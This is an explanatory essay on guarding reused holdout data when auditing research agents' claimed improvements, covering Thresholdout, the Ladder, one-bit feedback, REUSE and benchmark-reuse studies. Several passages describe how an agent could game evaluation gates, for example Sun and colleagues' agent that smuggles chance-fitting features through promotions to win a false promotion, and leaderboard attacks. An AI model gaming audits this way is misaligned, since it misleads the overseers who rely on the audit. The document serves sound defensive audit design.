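A mechanism that adds noise to every answer uses some of its privacy allowance on every query, even when the agent could have predicted the answer. Thresholdout avoids most of this use by comparing the holdout score with the score the agent already has from its training data, and revealing a holdout score only when the two disagree.

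The algorithm needs a training set that the agent can see, a holdout of n records that it can't, and three settings. The threshold T is the largest gap between the training and holdout scores that counts as agreement, apart from noise. The noise rate σ sets the scale of all the random numbers. The budget B is the number of disagreements the algorithm will report before it stops.

A query is a function φ that gives each record a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 when a model labels the record correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Writing train(φ) and hold(φ) for the two averages and Lap(b) for Laplace noise of scale b, the algorithm runs as follows:

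1. Draw γ from Lap(2σ) and set a working threshold of T + γ.
2. When a query φ arrives, refuse to answer if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise draw η from Lap(4σ) and check whether |hold(φ) − train(φ)| is greater than T + γ + η.
4. If it isn't, answer train(φ). The budget and the working threshold stay the same.
5. If it is, draw ξ from Lap(σ) and answer hold(φ) + ξ. Subtract one from the budget and draw a new γ.

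Suppose T is 0.04, σ is 0.002 and the budget is 10. An agent submits three models in turn:

| Training score | Holdout score | Gap | Typical answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.512 | 9 |
| 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.73 or about 0.69 | 9 or 8 |

For the first model, the algorithm normally returns the training score and uses none of the budget, because noise would push the threshold below the gap of 0.01 only about 1.6% of the time. The second model has overfitted its training data, so the algorithm returns a noisy holdout score and deducts one unit from the budget. For the third, the gap equals the threshold, so the algorithm is about equally likely to return the training score or a noisy holdout score. If it returns the training score of 0.73, it overstates the holdout score by 0.04, an error the auditor accepted by choosing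 that threshold.

### What Thresholdout guarantees

Thresholdout is (2B/(σn), 0)-differentially private. The number of queries doesn't appear in this formula, because agreements are free.

Suppose a series of agreements ends in one disagreement, and one holdout record changes. Every gap moves by at most 1/n. Raising the working threshold by 1/n preserves all the agreements, however many there are, and changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)), since γ has scale 2σ. To preserve the disagreement too, η has to fall by 2/n, which adds another factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)) because η has scale 4σ. The noisy holdout score returned at the end adds a factor of at most e^(1/(σn)). Each disagreement therefore uses 2/(σn) of the privacy allowance, and B of them use 2B/(σn).

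*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* also gives an (ε, δ) version with ε = √(32B ln(2/δ))/(σn), so ε grows only with the square root of the budget B. This version is the better of the two once B exceeds 8 ln(2/δ), which is about 116 when δ is one in a million.

The accuracy theorem combines this privacy with the transfer to validity. Suppose an agent will ask at most m queries, and the auditor wants every answer to be within τ of the population average, with a total failure probability of β. The auditor sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). Let a_i be the answer to query i, let P[φ_i] be its population average, and let Z_i be the number of queries so far whose training score was off by more than τ/2. Then, for a large enough holdout,

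Pr[for some i ≤ m, Z_i < B and |a_i − P[φ_i]| ≥ τ] ≤ β

All the answers are probably within τ of the truth until B queries have seriously overfitted the training data. When τ is 0.04, the proof allows 0.03 for the threshold, 0.005 for the noise in the comparison and 0.005 for the difference between holdout and population. A query whose training score is off by less than τ/2 doesn't use any of the budget, as long as the noise stays within its allowance.

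The necessary holdout size grows with the logarithm of m, so the number of queries can be exponential in n, but the budget must stay below roughly n². These rates omit large constants: with the settings of the short run above, a holdout of 10,000 items and a budget of 10 would give ε = 1, which guarantees nothing useful.

The theorem covers all m answers at once, so it limits the effect of luck as well as leakage. If an agent picks the best of a thousand answers, that answer will be too high by more than τ with probability at most β. Errors of up to τ are still possible, and the highest answers are the most likely to be too high. Thresholdout therefore doesn't prevent false promotions when the real gains are smaller than τ.

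### The 2015 experiment

Hardt and five coauthors tested Thresholdout on synthetic data, using a procedure modelled on Freedman's paradox. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman showed that analysts who select promising variables and then fit a model to them on the same data find strong relationships in pure noise.

The researchers generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 variables, and split them into a training set and a holdout of n = 10,000 records each. The variables were random draws from a normal distribution and the labels were coin tosses, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst measured how strongly each variable correlated with the label. It kept a variable only if the training and holdout correlations had the same sign and both were at least 1/√n, or 0.01, in size. From these it took the k variables with the largest training correlations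 and built a classifier that predicted the label by a vote among them, with each variable counted in the direction of its correlation.

With an ordinary holdout and 500 variables, the classifier averaged above 63% on both the training set and the holdout over 100 runs. The researchers also scored each classifier on 10,000 fresh records, where it did essentially no better than guessing.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the false 63%. The holdout correlation of a worthless variable is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.01. Among the correlations that exceed 0.01 in the right direction, the average is about 0.0153. When 500 such variables vote, the expected accuracy on the holdout is Φ(√500 × 0.0153), which is 63%. The holdout slightly overstates each variable's correlation, and the vote adds up these errors, much as in the majority-vote attack. Here the analyst followed a common and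 apparently careful procedure that checked every variable on held-out data.

The researchers then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04. For a worthless variable, the gap between its training and holdout correlations has a standard deviation of only about 0.014, so the algorithm would usually return the training correlation and reveal almost nothing about the holdout. The final classifier did no better than chance on the holdout, and Thresholdout reported its accuracy to within the threshold.

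A mechanism could pass that test by revealing nothing, so a second experiment included a real signal. The researchers shifted the averages of 20 variables by 0.06 in the direction of the label. An ideal classifier would use only those 20 and be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and the accuracy reported for it was again valid.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* notes that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard ways of reusing data, would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still have selected and tested on the same records. Specialized corrections exist for procedures that select variables and then fit a model, but Thresholdout works without any knowledge of the procedure. This matters more for research agents, because nobody can list their procedures in advance.

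The experiment is better evidence for the idea behind Thresholdout than for the theorem, because Thresholdout worked under conditions the theorem does not cover. The researchers used less noise than the proof requires and drew it from a normal distribution instead of a Laplace distribution. The correlations also had no fixed upper limit, although the theorem assumes scores between 0 and 1. The experiment tested only one simulated analyst, who was not trying to defeat Thresholdout.

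### Auditing a claimed improvement

Hardt suggested in 2015 that a company could use a reusable holdout to protect the internal benchmark it tests improvements on before deploying them. Auditing a research agent's claim to have beaten a tuned baseline is much the same task.

The auditor would first fix the metric, the rule for tuning the baseline and the settings of Thresholdout, and then draw the holdout. The agent would submit two finished programs, the new method and the baseline, having tuned both without the holdout. On each holdout item x, the auditor would run both and compute the difference new(x) − base(x), which lies between −1 and 1. Thresholdout expects numbers between 0 and 1, so the query would be

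φ(x) = (1 + new(x) − base(x)) / 2

An average of 0.52 then means a gain of 4 points, and a tolerance of 0.01 on φ corresponds to 2 points of gain. If the claim concerns an average over several seeds, the auditor can average each item's scores over those seeds before taking the difference.

Paired differences cancel item difficulty. Suppose both methods are about 80% accurate and exactly one of them is right on 10% of items. On a holdout of 10,000 items, the measured gain has a standard error of about 0.32 points. If the auditor tested the methods on separate holdouts of that size, the standard error would be 0.57 points. The Laplace noise doesn't shrink in the same way, because it depends on the largest change one record could cause, not on how much the differences vary.

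If a neural network has memorized its training set, its training score is near 100%, so almost every query would show a disagreement with the holdout and use up budget. But the accuracy theorem doesn't require the first estimate to come from the training set. The auditor can replace train(φ) with the result on a separate development set, or with the gain that the agent claims. Thresholdout then either confirms the claim or corrects it. A one-sided version reacts only when a claim is too high, so modest claims never use budget.

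Suppose the tolerance is 2 points of gain, which sets the threshold at 1.5 points. The auditor accepts a claim only if the answer is above 2 points, because the true gain is reliably positive only above that level.

| Claimed gain | Gain on holdout | Answer | Budget spent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0 | Accept |
| 4.0 | 0.3 | About 0.3 | 1 | Reject |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | Reject |

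In the last row, Thresholdout returns the claimed 1.2 points because the claim is within the threshold of the holdout result. An auditor who took any positive answer as confirmation would accept a worthless change. A method that was really 1.2 points better would get the same answer and also be rejected. This is a serious limitation late in a search, when most real gains are small. The auditor can detect smaller gains only by lowering τ, and the data required grow at least as fast as 1/τ².

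If a laboratory runs fifty agents against one holdout and copies the best, all fifty must share one privacy budget. The agents can exchange answers freely without losing the guarantee, but only if the privacy calculation includes every answer any of them received. One careless agent could then use up the budget for the others, and the auditor would have to collect a new holdout. Screening claims on ordinary development data first would reduce that risk.

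### What the guarantee assumes

The accuracy theorem requires the holdout records to be independent draws from the population. Many benchmarks don't satisfy this. If 10,000 questions concern only 500 documents, a model that happens to suit one document gains on about 20 questions at once. The auditor should then treat each document as one record, which leaves a holdout of 500. The general max-information bound for ε-private transcripts holds for dependent data, but it is much weaker, and the auditor would still need to know how far scores on such data differ from the population average.

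Scores also need fixed limits. Accuracy has them, but the logarithmic loss that researchers use for language models doesn't, because one confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. An auditor can cap the loss per item, but the guarantee then applies to the capped loss.

The agent must have no access to the holdout except through the mechanism. A readable file, an error message that quotes a test item or a list of per-item results would bypass it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes suitable precautions for research agents. Its experiments kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace and let the agent reach them only through an evaluation program.

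Pretraining is harder to control. If a language model saw the holdout items during pretraining, it may remember them, and noise added later can't remove that knowledge. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* banned pretrained networks in its experiments on tasks where their training data might overlap with the test data. The paper describes memorization by the agent itself as unlikely, partly because the agent improved over many rounds instead of starting with its best model. But it doesn't rule this out, and recommends using datasets newer than the model's training data.

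Finally, the holdout has to test the right question. Thresholdout protects the estimate of an average over whatever population the auditor sampled. In Smith's DNA experiment, the synthetic cases differed from real genomes, so an auditor could have protected a synthetic holdout perfectly and still approved programs that failed on real genomes. Thresholdout also doesn't correct a baseline with a poor tuning rule or a metric that misses what matters.

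### Use with research agents

No published study appears to have run Thresholdout with research agents. The closest experiment is in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, by Aaron Roth, one of Thresholdout's inventors, and two colleagues. They protected the validation set with one-bit feedback instead.

Other work from 2026 on self-improving agents uses different protections. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* cites the reusable holdout but requires a fresh audit sample for each candidate, collected after the candidate is final. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* reuses its validation data but limits overfitting by counting the states a run could reach. Sun and colleagues analyze gates with fixed, noiseless thresholds. They prove that if those thresholds are too low for the number of comparisons,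 an agent that sees only past promotion decisions can almost certainly obtain a false promotion.

It is therefore unknown how long a budget would last in practice, but *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* has results that allow a rough guess. In its ordinary runs, agents saw exact validation scores for up to several hundred rounds, and on all eight datasets those scores stayed close to the scores on a separate holdout. If an auditor had used the validation score as the first estimate and Thresholdout to guard the separate holdout, few queries would have used any of the budget, unless the threshold was very small. When the researchers provoked the agents to overfit, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. With a threshold below those gaps, agents like these would use up a budget of 10 quickly.

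## The case for answering only pass or fail

Thresholdout lets an agent see scores and uses noise to limit what they reveal. An auditor could instead add no noise, tell the agent only whether each submission passed, and count the answers. The guarantee then comes from the small number of different answer sequences the agent could have received.

### Counting the possible answers

As in Gallego's proof, the results an agent could reach form a list that exists before anyone draws the holdout. If the auditor's complete record of answers can take only M forms, the list has at most M results. If a result chosen in advance would mislead the auditor with probability at most q, the probability that at least one result on the list does so is at most M × q. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* proves this in one line by adding the M probabilities, a step called a union bound.

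For scores between 0 and 1 on a holdout of n items, it follows that the agent's final model has a holdout score within

√(ln(2M/β) / (2n))

of its population performance, with probability at least 1 − β. On 5,000 items at 95% confidence, the margin is 1.9 points if only one record is possible, 3.3 points for a thousand and 4.2 points for a million.

Gallego's limit uses the same counting but allows for every sequence of bits, so a thousand one-bit answers left a margin of about 19 points on 10,000 items. The count is far smaller if passes are rare. An agent that makes up to a thousand submissions and stops after its third pass can reach at most a billion different submissions, or the equivalent of about 30 bits instead of 1,000. The margin on the same holdout is then about 3.5 points.

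The answers can be exact. Changing one record can turn a fail into a pass if the score is close to the pass mark, which differential privacy would not allow, but the agent still learns only one bit. So the auditor can use any test with a known error rate for a single claim fixed in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* points out that the measure need not be bounded, so an auditor could test logarithmic loss without capping it. The paper's algorithm of this kind, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a variable-selection procedure picks much the same variables there as on the training data.

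### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok, in *The Generic Holdout*, turn this principle into a routine for scientists, as an alternative to preregistration. The scientist explores one part of the data freely, proposes a hypothesis together with a test, and learns only whether the hypothesis passed on the holdout. The scientist does not see the p-value. The process ends after k passes or s tests, whichever comes first. If each test would pass a false hypothesis fixed in advance with probability at most q, the chance of accepting any false hypothesis is at most

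s^k × q

If k is 1, this is the ordinary correction for s tests, so adapting to the answers requires no further correction. Nakkiran and Błasiok explain why with a thought experiment. A scientist could pretend that every hypothesis had failed and write down what to try next each time. The list would not depend on the holdout, and it would match the real sequence up to the first pass. The real answers only save the scientist from working out the rest of the list, which matters when each hypothesis takes days of computing.

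Allowing more passes requires stricter tests, and so more data. With up to 1,000 tests and a total error of 5%, each test needs an error rate of 1 in 20,000 if the scientist stops at the first pass, and 1 in 20 billion if the scientist stops at the third. But the data required grow only with k log s, where k is the number of passes and s is the number of tests, so stopping at the third pass takes only about 2.4 times as many items as stopping at the first.

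Thresholdout uses up its budget whenever a submission has overfitted the training data, whereas the Generic Holdout uses up its budget on passes, so an agent can submit many bad ideas before it finds a good one. Nakkiran and Błasiok put the limit on bad hypotheses at exponentially many in the size of the holdout, compared with quadratically many for Thresholdout. This suits research agents, which fail far more often than they succeed. Even the loosest rule in the experiment by Sun and colleagues accepted a change in only about 14 of 200 rounds. The same bound also applies to an audit that nearly every submission passes and that ends after k failures.

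A pass does not show how large an effect is. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest estimating the size on a second, smaller holdout, used only for hypotheses that have already passed.

### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard has to show scores, but Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to show as few as possible. The organizer picks a step size η, and the Ladder displays the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than η, the Ladder displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the display stays the same, and the competitor learns only that the submission did not improve on it by enough.

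Suppose the step is 1 point and the display shows 80%. A submission that scores 60% or 80.6% leaves the display unchanged, but one that scores 81.3% changes it to 81%.

The display can rise only about 1/η times between 0 and 1. To write down everything the competitors have learned, it is enough to list the rounds in which the display rose and the new value each time. With k submissions, this takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits. A smaller step makes the display more precise but allows more rises, which reveal more. The best compromise gives a worst-case error of about

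(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for the best true score so far. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, while the majority-vote attack makes the error of an ordinary leaderboard grow with √k. No method can have an error below about √(log k / n), even if competitors choose all their submissions in advance.

The theorem's constants are large. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, it allows an error of about 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of step. The theorem is more useful for describing how error grows than for setting the margin in an actual audit.

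Blum and Hardt therefore tested a version with no step size to choose. It compares the new submission item by item with the best earlier one, and updates the display if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. This corresponds to a significance level of about 15%, with no correction for repeated tests, so they call the test mainly heuristic.

This version held up well against the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels. The attackers kept only the labelings that had raised the displayed score, since they knew nothing about the others. Each new best score is harder to beat by chance, so k random submissions raise the score only about log k times. The final displayed score was no higher than luck would produce among that many random labelings.

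Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, from 1,785 submissions by 200 teams. In the top ten of the final ranking, only sixth and eighth place swapped. In the public ranking, the submissions in fifth, sixth and seventh place changed order. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors.

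### Whether noise would help

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a leaderboard is easy to overfit if it is too precise and uninformative if it is too coarse. Adding noise is another way to reduce precision, and there is a good argument for adding some to the Ladder.

The majority-vote attack fails against the Ladder because random labelings soon stop beating the best score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows how an attacker could keep getting new scores. If some holdout items are so easy that the attacker knows their labels, the attacker could mislabel these on purpose at first and correct a few with each submission, so that every submission beats the last. Each new score would then reveal how well the random labels did on the other items.

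Hardt proves that if a leaderboard's released scores stay close to the real holdout scores, its worst-case error cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of holdout items. Adding Laplace noise to the comparisons and the released scores improves the rate to about n^(−0.4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error for 10,000 items is then 2.5 points instead of 4.6. In simulations, normal noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n (3 points for 10,000 items) mostly neutralized the attack.

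So an auditor who wants to publish scores should probably add noise, but one who only has to accept or reject claims can reveal less by publishing no scores.

### One bit per submission

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reduces the Ladder's feedback to one bit per submission. The agent submits a model and learns only whether that model beat the best one so far. Any improvement on the holdout counts, since there is no minimum step. The auditor sets in advance the maximum number of submissions, T, and the maximum number of improvements, and the run ends when it reaches either limit.

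The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the time of the j-th improvement, the record is therefore completely described by the rounds in which the earlier ones happened. The number of possible records is at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If β_j is the share of the total error assigned to the j-th improvement, the accuracy of that model on the holdout is within

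√(ln(2N_j/β_j) / (2n))

of its population accuracy. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements, 5,000 items and a total error of 5% shared equally, the margins are as follows.

| Improvement | Possible records | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

Allowing for fourteen million possible records only doubles the margin. If the auditor set no limit on improvements and allowed for all 2^50 bit sequences, the margin for a single final model would be 6.2 points. For classifiers whose accuracy is far from 50%, a sharper inequality can cut the margins in the table by up to half.

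The bound certifies a model's accuracy, but a positive answer doesn't prove that the model is better than the one before it. The agent gets a positive answer even if its new model gained only one item out of 5,000 by luck. The auditor can be confident of real progress only when the two models' intervals don't overlap, which here requires a gain of several points. Comparing the models item by item can detect smaller gains.

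### REUSE

Sun and colleagues combine item-by-item comparison with counting in a method called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on the population.

The guarantee assumes that the holdout is a random sample independent of the development data, the starting system and the agent's randomness, and that it influences the search only through the decisions to accept or reject. Under these assumptions, the agent can use any model and any strategy.

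Each round has four steps:

1. The agent proposes K candidates, using its development data and the earlier decisions.
2. For each candidate, the auditor counts the holdout tasks on which the candidate succeeds and the current system fails (n₊), and those on which the reverse happens (n₋). Tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't matter.
3. The auditor calculates the probability of getting at least n₊ heads in n₊ + n₋ tosses of a fair coin. This is the p-value of the paired sign test. A candidate that is no better than the current system wins at most half of their disagreements on average, so a very small p-value is strong evidence of improvement.
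4. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most half of an error budget δ. If several pass, the auditor promotes the one with the largest gain. The agent learns only which candidate won, if any.

The auditor uses the other half of δ for a lower bound on the size of each gain. It adds these bounds up in a running certificate of total progress, which the agent doesn't see during the search.

In round t, after p earlier promotions, the error budget for each candidate is

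δ = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1))

with w_t = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v_p = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The weights w_t add up to 1 over all rounds, and the weights v_p add up to 1 over all possible numbers of promotions. They let the auditor spread the total error α over a search without deciding in advance how long it will last.

The denominator counts decision histories. Suppose each round has eight candidates and three of the first 19 rounds end in a promotion. There are C(19, 3) = 969 ways to place the promotions and 8³ = 512 ways to choose the winners, which makes 496,128 histories. Each history determines the current system and the next eight candidates without reference to the holdout, so 3,969,024 comparisons could have taken place in round 20.

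The auditor makes only eight of the four million possible comparisons, but the holdout has influenced which eight. An ordinary correction for eight tests per round would not account for this influence. REUSE gives all four million comparisons an equal share of the budget, so it doesn't matter which eight the auditor makes.

### How large a gain has to be

A larger holdout makes small gains easier to detect, while a smaller δ makes them harder. If d is the probability that the candidate and the current system get different results on a random task, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

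√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n)

Take round 20 after three promotions, with eight candidates, α = 0.05, d = 0.1 and 10,000 items:

1. The weights are 1/(20 × 21) = 1/420 and 1/(4 × 5) = 1/20, so the budget for this round and number of promotions is 0.05/8,400, or about 6 in a million.
2. Dividing by 3,969,024 comparisons gives δ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹².
3. ln(2/δ) is about 27.9, so the minimum gain is √(2 × 0.1 × 27.9/10,000) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points.

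The two systems disagree on about 1,000 tasks, and the candidate has to win roughly 618 of them and lose 382. A single test at the 5% level would accept about 526 wins and 474 losses, a gain of only half a point.

| Round | Earlier promotions | δ | Minimum gain, 10,000 items | Minimum gain, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |
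| 20 | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 6 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3.4 points | 7.6 points |

Promotions increase the required gain much more than failed rounds do. This is awkward because the gains still available usually shrink as the search succeeds.

The Generic Holdout would be slightly more sensitive here if the auditor knew in advance that the run would end after 160 tests or four passes. Each test would have an error rate of 0.05/160⁴, and the minimum gain would be about 2.2 points. REUSE needs a larger gain because it keeps part of its budget for later rounds and uses another part for the certificate.

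The extra strictness after each promotion is more than an artifact of a cautious proof. Sun and colleagues construct an agent that defeats fixed-threshold gates if the thresholds rise too slowly. It adds a worthless feature to each candidate and, where the threshold is high, a small real improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the feature scores well on the holdout by chance. Each promotion thus identifies one feature that does so. After enough promotions, the agent combines these features into a final candidate that passes with no real gain. This is the majority-vote attack using only promotion decisions. To stop it after P promotions in t rounds, the auditor needs an exponent, ln(1/δ), of roughly P ln(Kt/P), and REUSE's grows at about that rate. The proof uses scores that are not simply pass or fail, so it doesn't settle how strict the sign test has to be.

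### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in the same 200-round loop that produced the 75 false promotions. The task was to tell one type of forest cover from six others, using data from Covertype. The results below are for a holdout of 2,000 examples.

| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
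| 5% divided among 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

With 10,000 examples, REUSE and the best-of-eight rule both gained 7.19 points, but REUSE made no false promotions while the best-of-eight rule made 71. REUSE therefore eliminated false promotions with almost no loss in final performance.

REUSE gained much more than the rule in the second row, even though its thresholds protect against more, because the two methods used the holdout differently. The simpler rule tested every candidate on the holdout in every round. REUSE let the agent build up changes on a development set of 20,000 examples, and tested a draft on the holdout only when it already looked significantly better on the development set. This happened about four times per run.

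Such screening makes the count much smaller, because the auditor tests one candidate at a time, so K is 1, and only rounds that use the holdout count toward t. For a fourth submission after three promotions, δ is 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. With d = 0.1 and 10,000 items, the minimum gain is 1.4 points instead of 2.4. When Sun and colleagues had a version of REUSE test one candidate on the holdout in every round, it made only 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, though again none were false. So much of the method's success came from its large development set.

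A further experiment checked whether the holdout test added anything to this screening. The researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and let weak drafts through. REUSE then rejected all nine worthless submissions and made no false promotion among 47. Without the test, there were six false promotions in ten runs. As in the main experiment, the final systems were about equally good with or without the test, so it improved the reliability of the findings more than the quality of the systems.

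The certificates were valid in all 60 runs but understated the gain. With 2,000 examples, the running certificate guaranteed an average gain of 0.92 points, while the real gain was 7.02. A direct comparison of the final system with the starting one, also corrected for the possible histories, guaranteed 3.10 points. With 10,000 examples, the running certificate guaranteed 2.67 points and the direct comparison 5.33, while the real gain was 7.19.

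This evidence is still narrow because the agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, and it could only adjust the settings of a standard classification program on a single dataset. A stronger agent that writes its own code would have more ways to fit a holdout. The theorem would still apply if both assumptions held, but the experiment can't show how many of that agent's real improvements the strict thresholds would reject.

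### Whether one bit is enough to learn from

One objection is that agents need scores to make progress. A scientist who hears only "fail" can't tell a near miss from a hopeless idea and may abandon a promising line of research.

The objection is usually weak because the agent has sources of feedback other than the holdout. In the forest-cover experiment, the agent saw its accuracy on the development set and its error rates on 14 subsets of it. It needed the holdout only to confirm what it had learned there. On all eight datasets in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, even agents limited to one-bit answers on their validation set matched or slightly beat agents that saw exact scores.

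An auditor can also say more than pass or fail, as long as the count includes the extra information. Sun and colleagues suggest rounded scores as a possible extension. In the example with 50 submissions and 5,000 items, if the auditor added a score with 16 possible values to each of the seven positive answers, the margin for the last model would grow from 4.7 to about 6.2 points. If the auditor gave such a score after all 50 submissions, the margin would be about 12 points. Details about successes therefore widen the margin much less than details about failures. Blum and Hardt also chose to give details only about successes in the Ladder.

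Small real gains are a more serious problem. In round 20 of the worked example, ten changes that each add half a point would probably all fail, although together they would add 5 points. An agent can get around this by combining them on development data and submitting the bundle, as REUSE's drafts did. The audit then certifies only the bundle, and some of the changes in it may be worthless. This is fine for a laboratory that only wants a better system, but one that wants to know which ideas work would need a larger holdout or fresh data to test the changes one by one.

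## The case that reused test data wear out slowly

All of these safeguards have drawbacks. Thresholdout adds noise, REUSE rejects small real gains, and both need a large holdout. Skeptics doubt that the protection usually justifies these drawbacks. Machine learning researchers have reused the same few test sets for years, and studies with fresh data have found much less damage than worst-case theory allows.

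### New images for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with 10,000 test images. By 2018 researchers had competed on it for almost ten years, often choosing models by their test scores. If this had caused serious adaptive overfitting, the models would do worse on images that nobody had used before.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new test images from the same archive as the originals. They matched the mix of subjects within each category, so the airplanes again included many stealth bombers. All 30 models they tested lost accuracy on the new images. Two popular families of networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and retuning recovered only about 0.6 points.

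A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested more models and added 10,000 new images for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. On new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
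| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The sampling error from drawing new images is only about 1 point, too small to explain these drops. Either the models had overfitted the old images, or the new images were slightly harder. One way to tell is to compare older models with newer ones. The newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if adaptive overfitting had inflated the old scores, theirs should have been inflated the most and fallen the furthest.

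Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new ones, and on ImageNet the figure was 1.1. The models' ranking hardly changed. Progress on the old test sets was therefore real, even though the models didn't reach the same scores on the new ones.

Harder images are a plausible cause of the drops. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets, all correctly labeled, which differed in how often crowd workers had matched the images to their categories. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set for the images workers chose most often, and 12 points lower for the set whose selection rate was closest to the original's. A small change in how people filtered the images therefore moved accuracy by 14 points.

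Preserved rankings don't rule out all overfitting because, as Recht and colleagues admit, tuning on a test set might inflate all scores by about the same amount. AlexNet is some evidence against this. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, note that its creators developed it on the 2010 ImageNet data, perhaps without using the 2012 test images. Its score still fell by 12.5 points, more than the scores of newer networks whose creators had years to tune on those images.

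Rankings are also less reliable when only one competitor tunes on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites a model that was deliberately tuned this way and reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. An audit that compares an agent's new method with an old baseline could have the same problem if the agent tuned only the new method on the holdout.

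### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part, which avoids the problem of harder images. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition but learn their private scores only at the end, so the difference between the two scores directly estimates adaptive overfitting.

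*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, private scores rose almost one for one with public scores. The largest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test items, and even the top tenth of its submissions showed little sign of overfitting. A majority-vote attack with the same number of queries on as many yes-or-no items would have produced a false gain of about 12 points.

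The best submissions in some other competitions showed mild overfitting. Their public and private scores differed more often than chance would predict, but only by about 1 point. Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had unusual data. One had a split that wasn't really random, one used recordings from only seven people, and three had at most 209 items in one part of the test set. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

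These results changed how some specialists see benchmarks. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), which argues for testing AI through competitions, calls the findings deeply surprising and concludes that overfitting from reuse wasn't the main issue.

### Why ordinary research overfits so little

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers already behave somewhat like their Ladder. People mostly build on clear improvements over the best earlier result and ignore the rest, so they use little of what the test scores reveal. But this protection weakens when a benchmark covers several tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that publish the task-by-task results of any submission that no earlier submission matches on every task. An attacker could use even this restricted feedback to inflate the best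 score and put the wrong model in first place.

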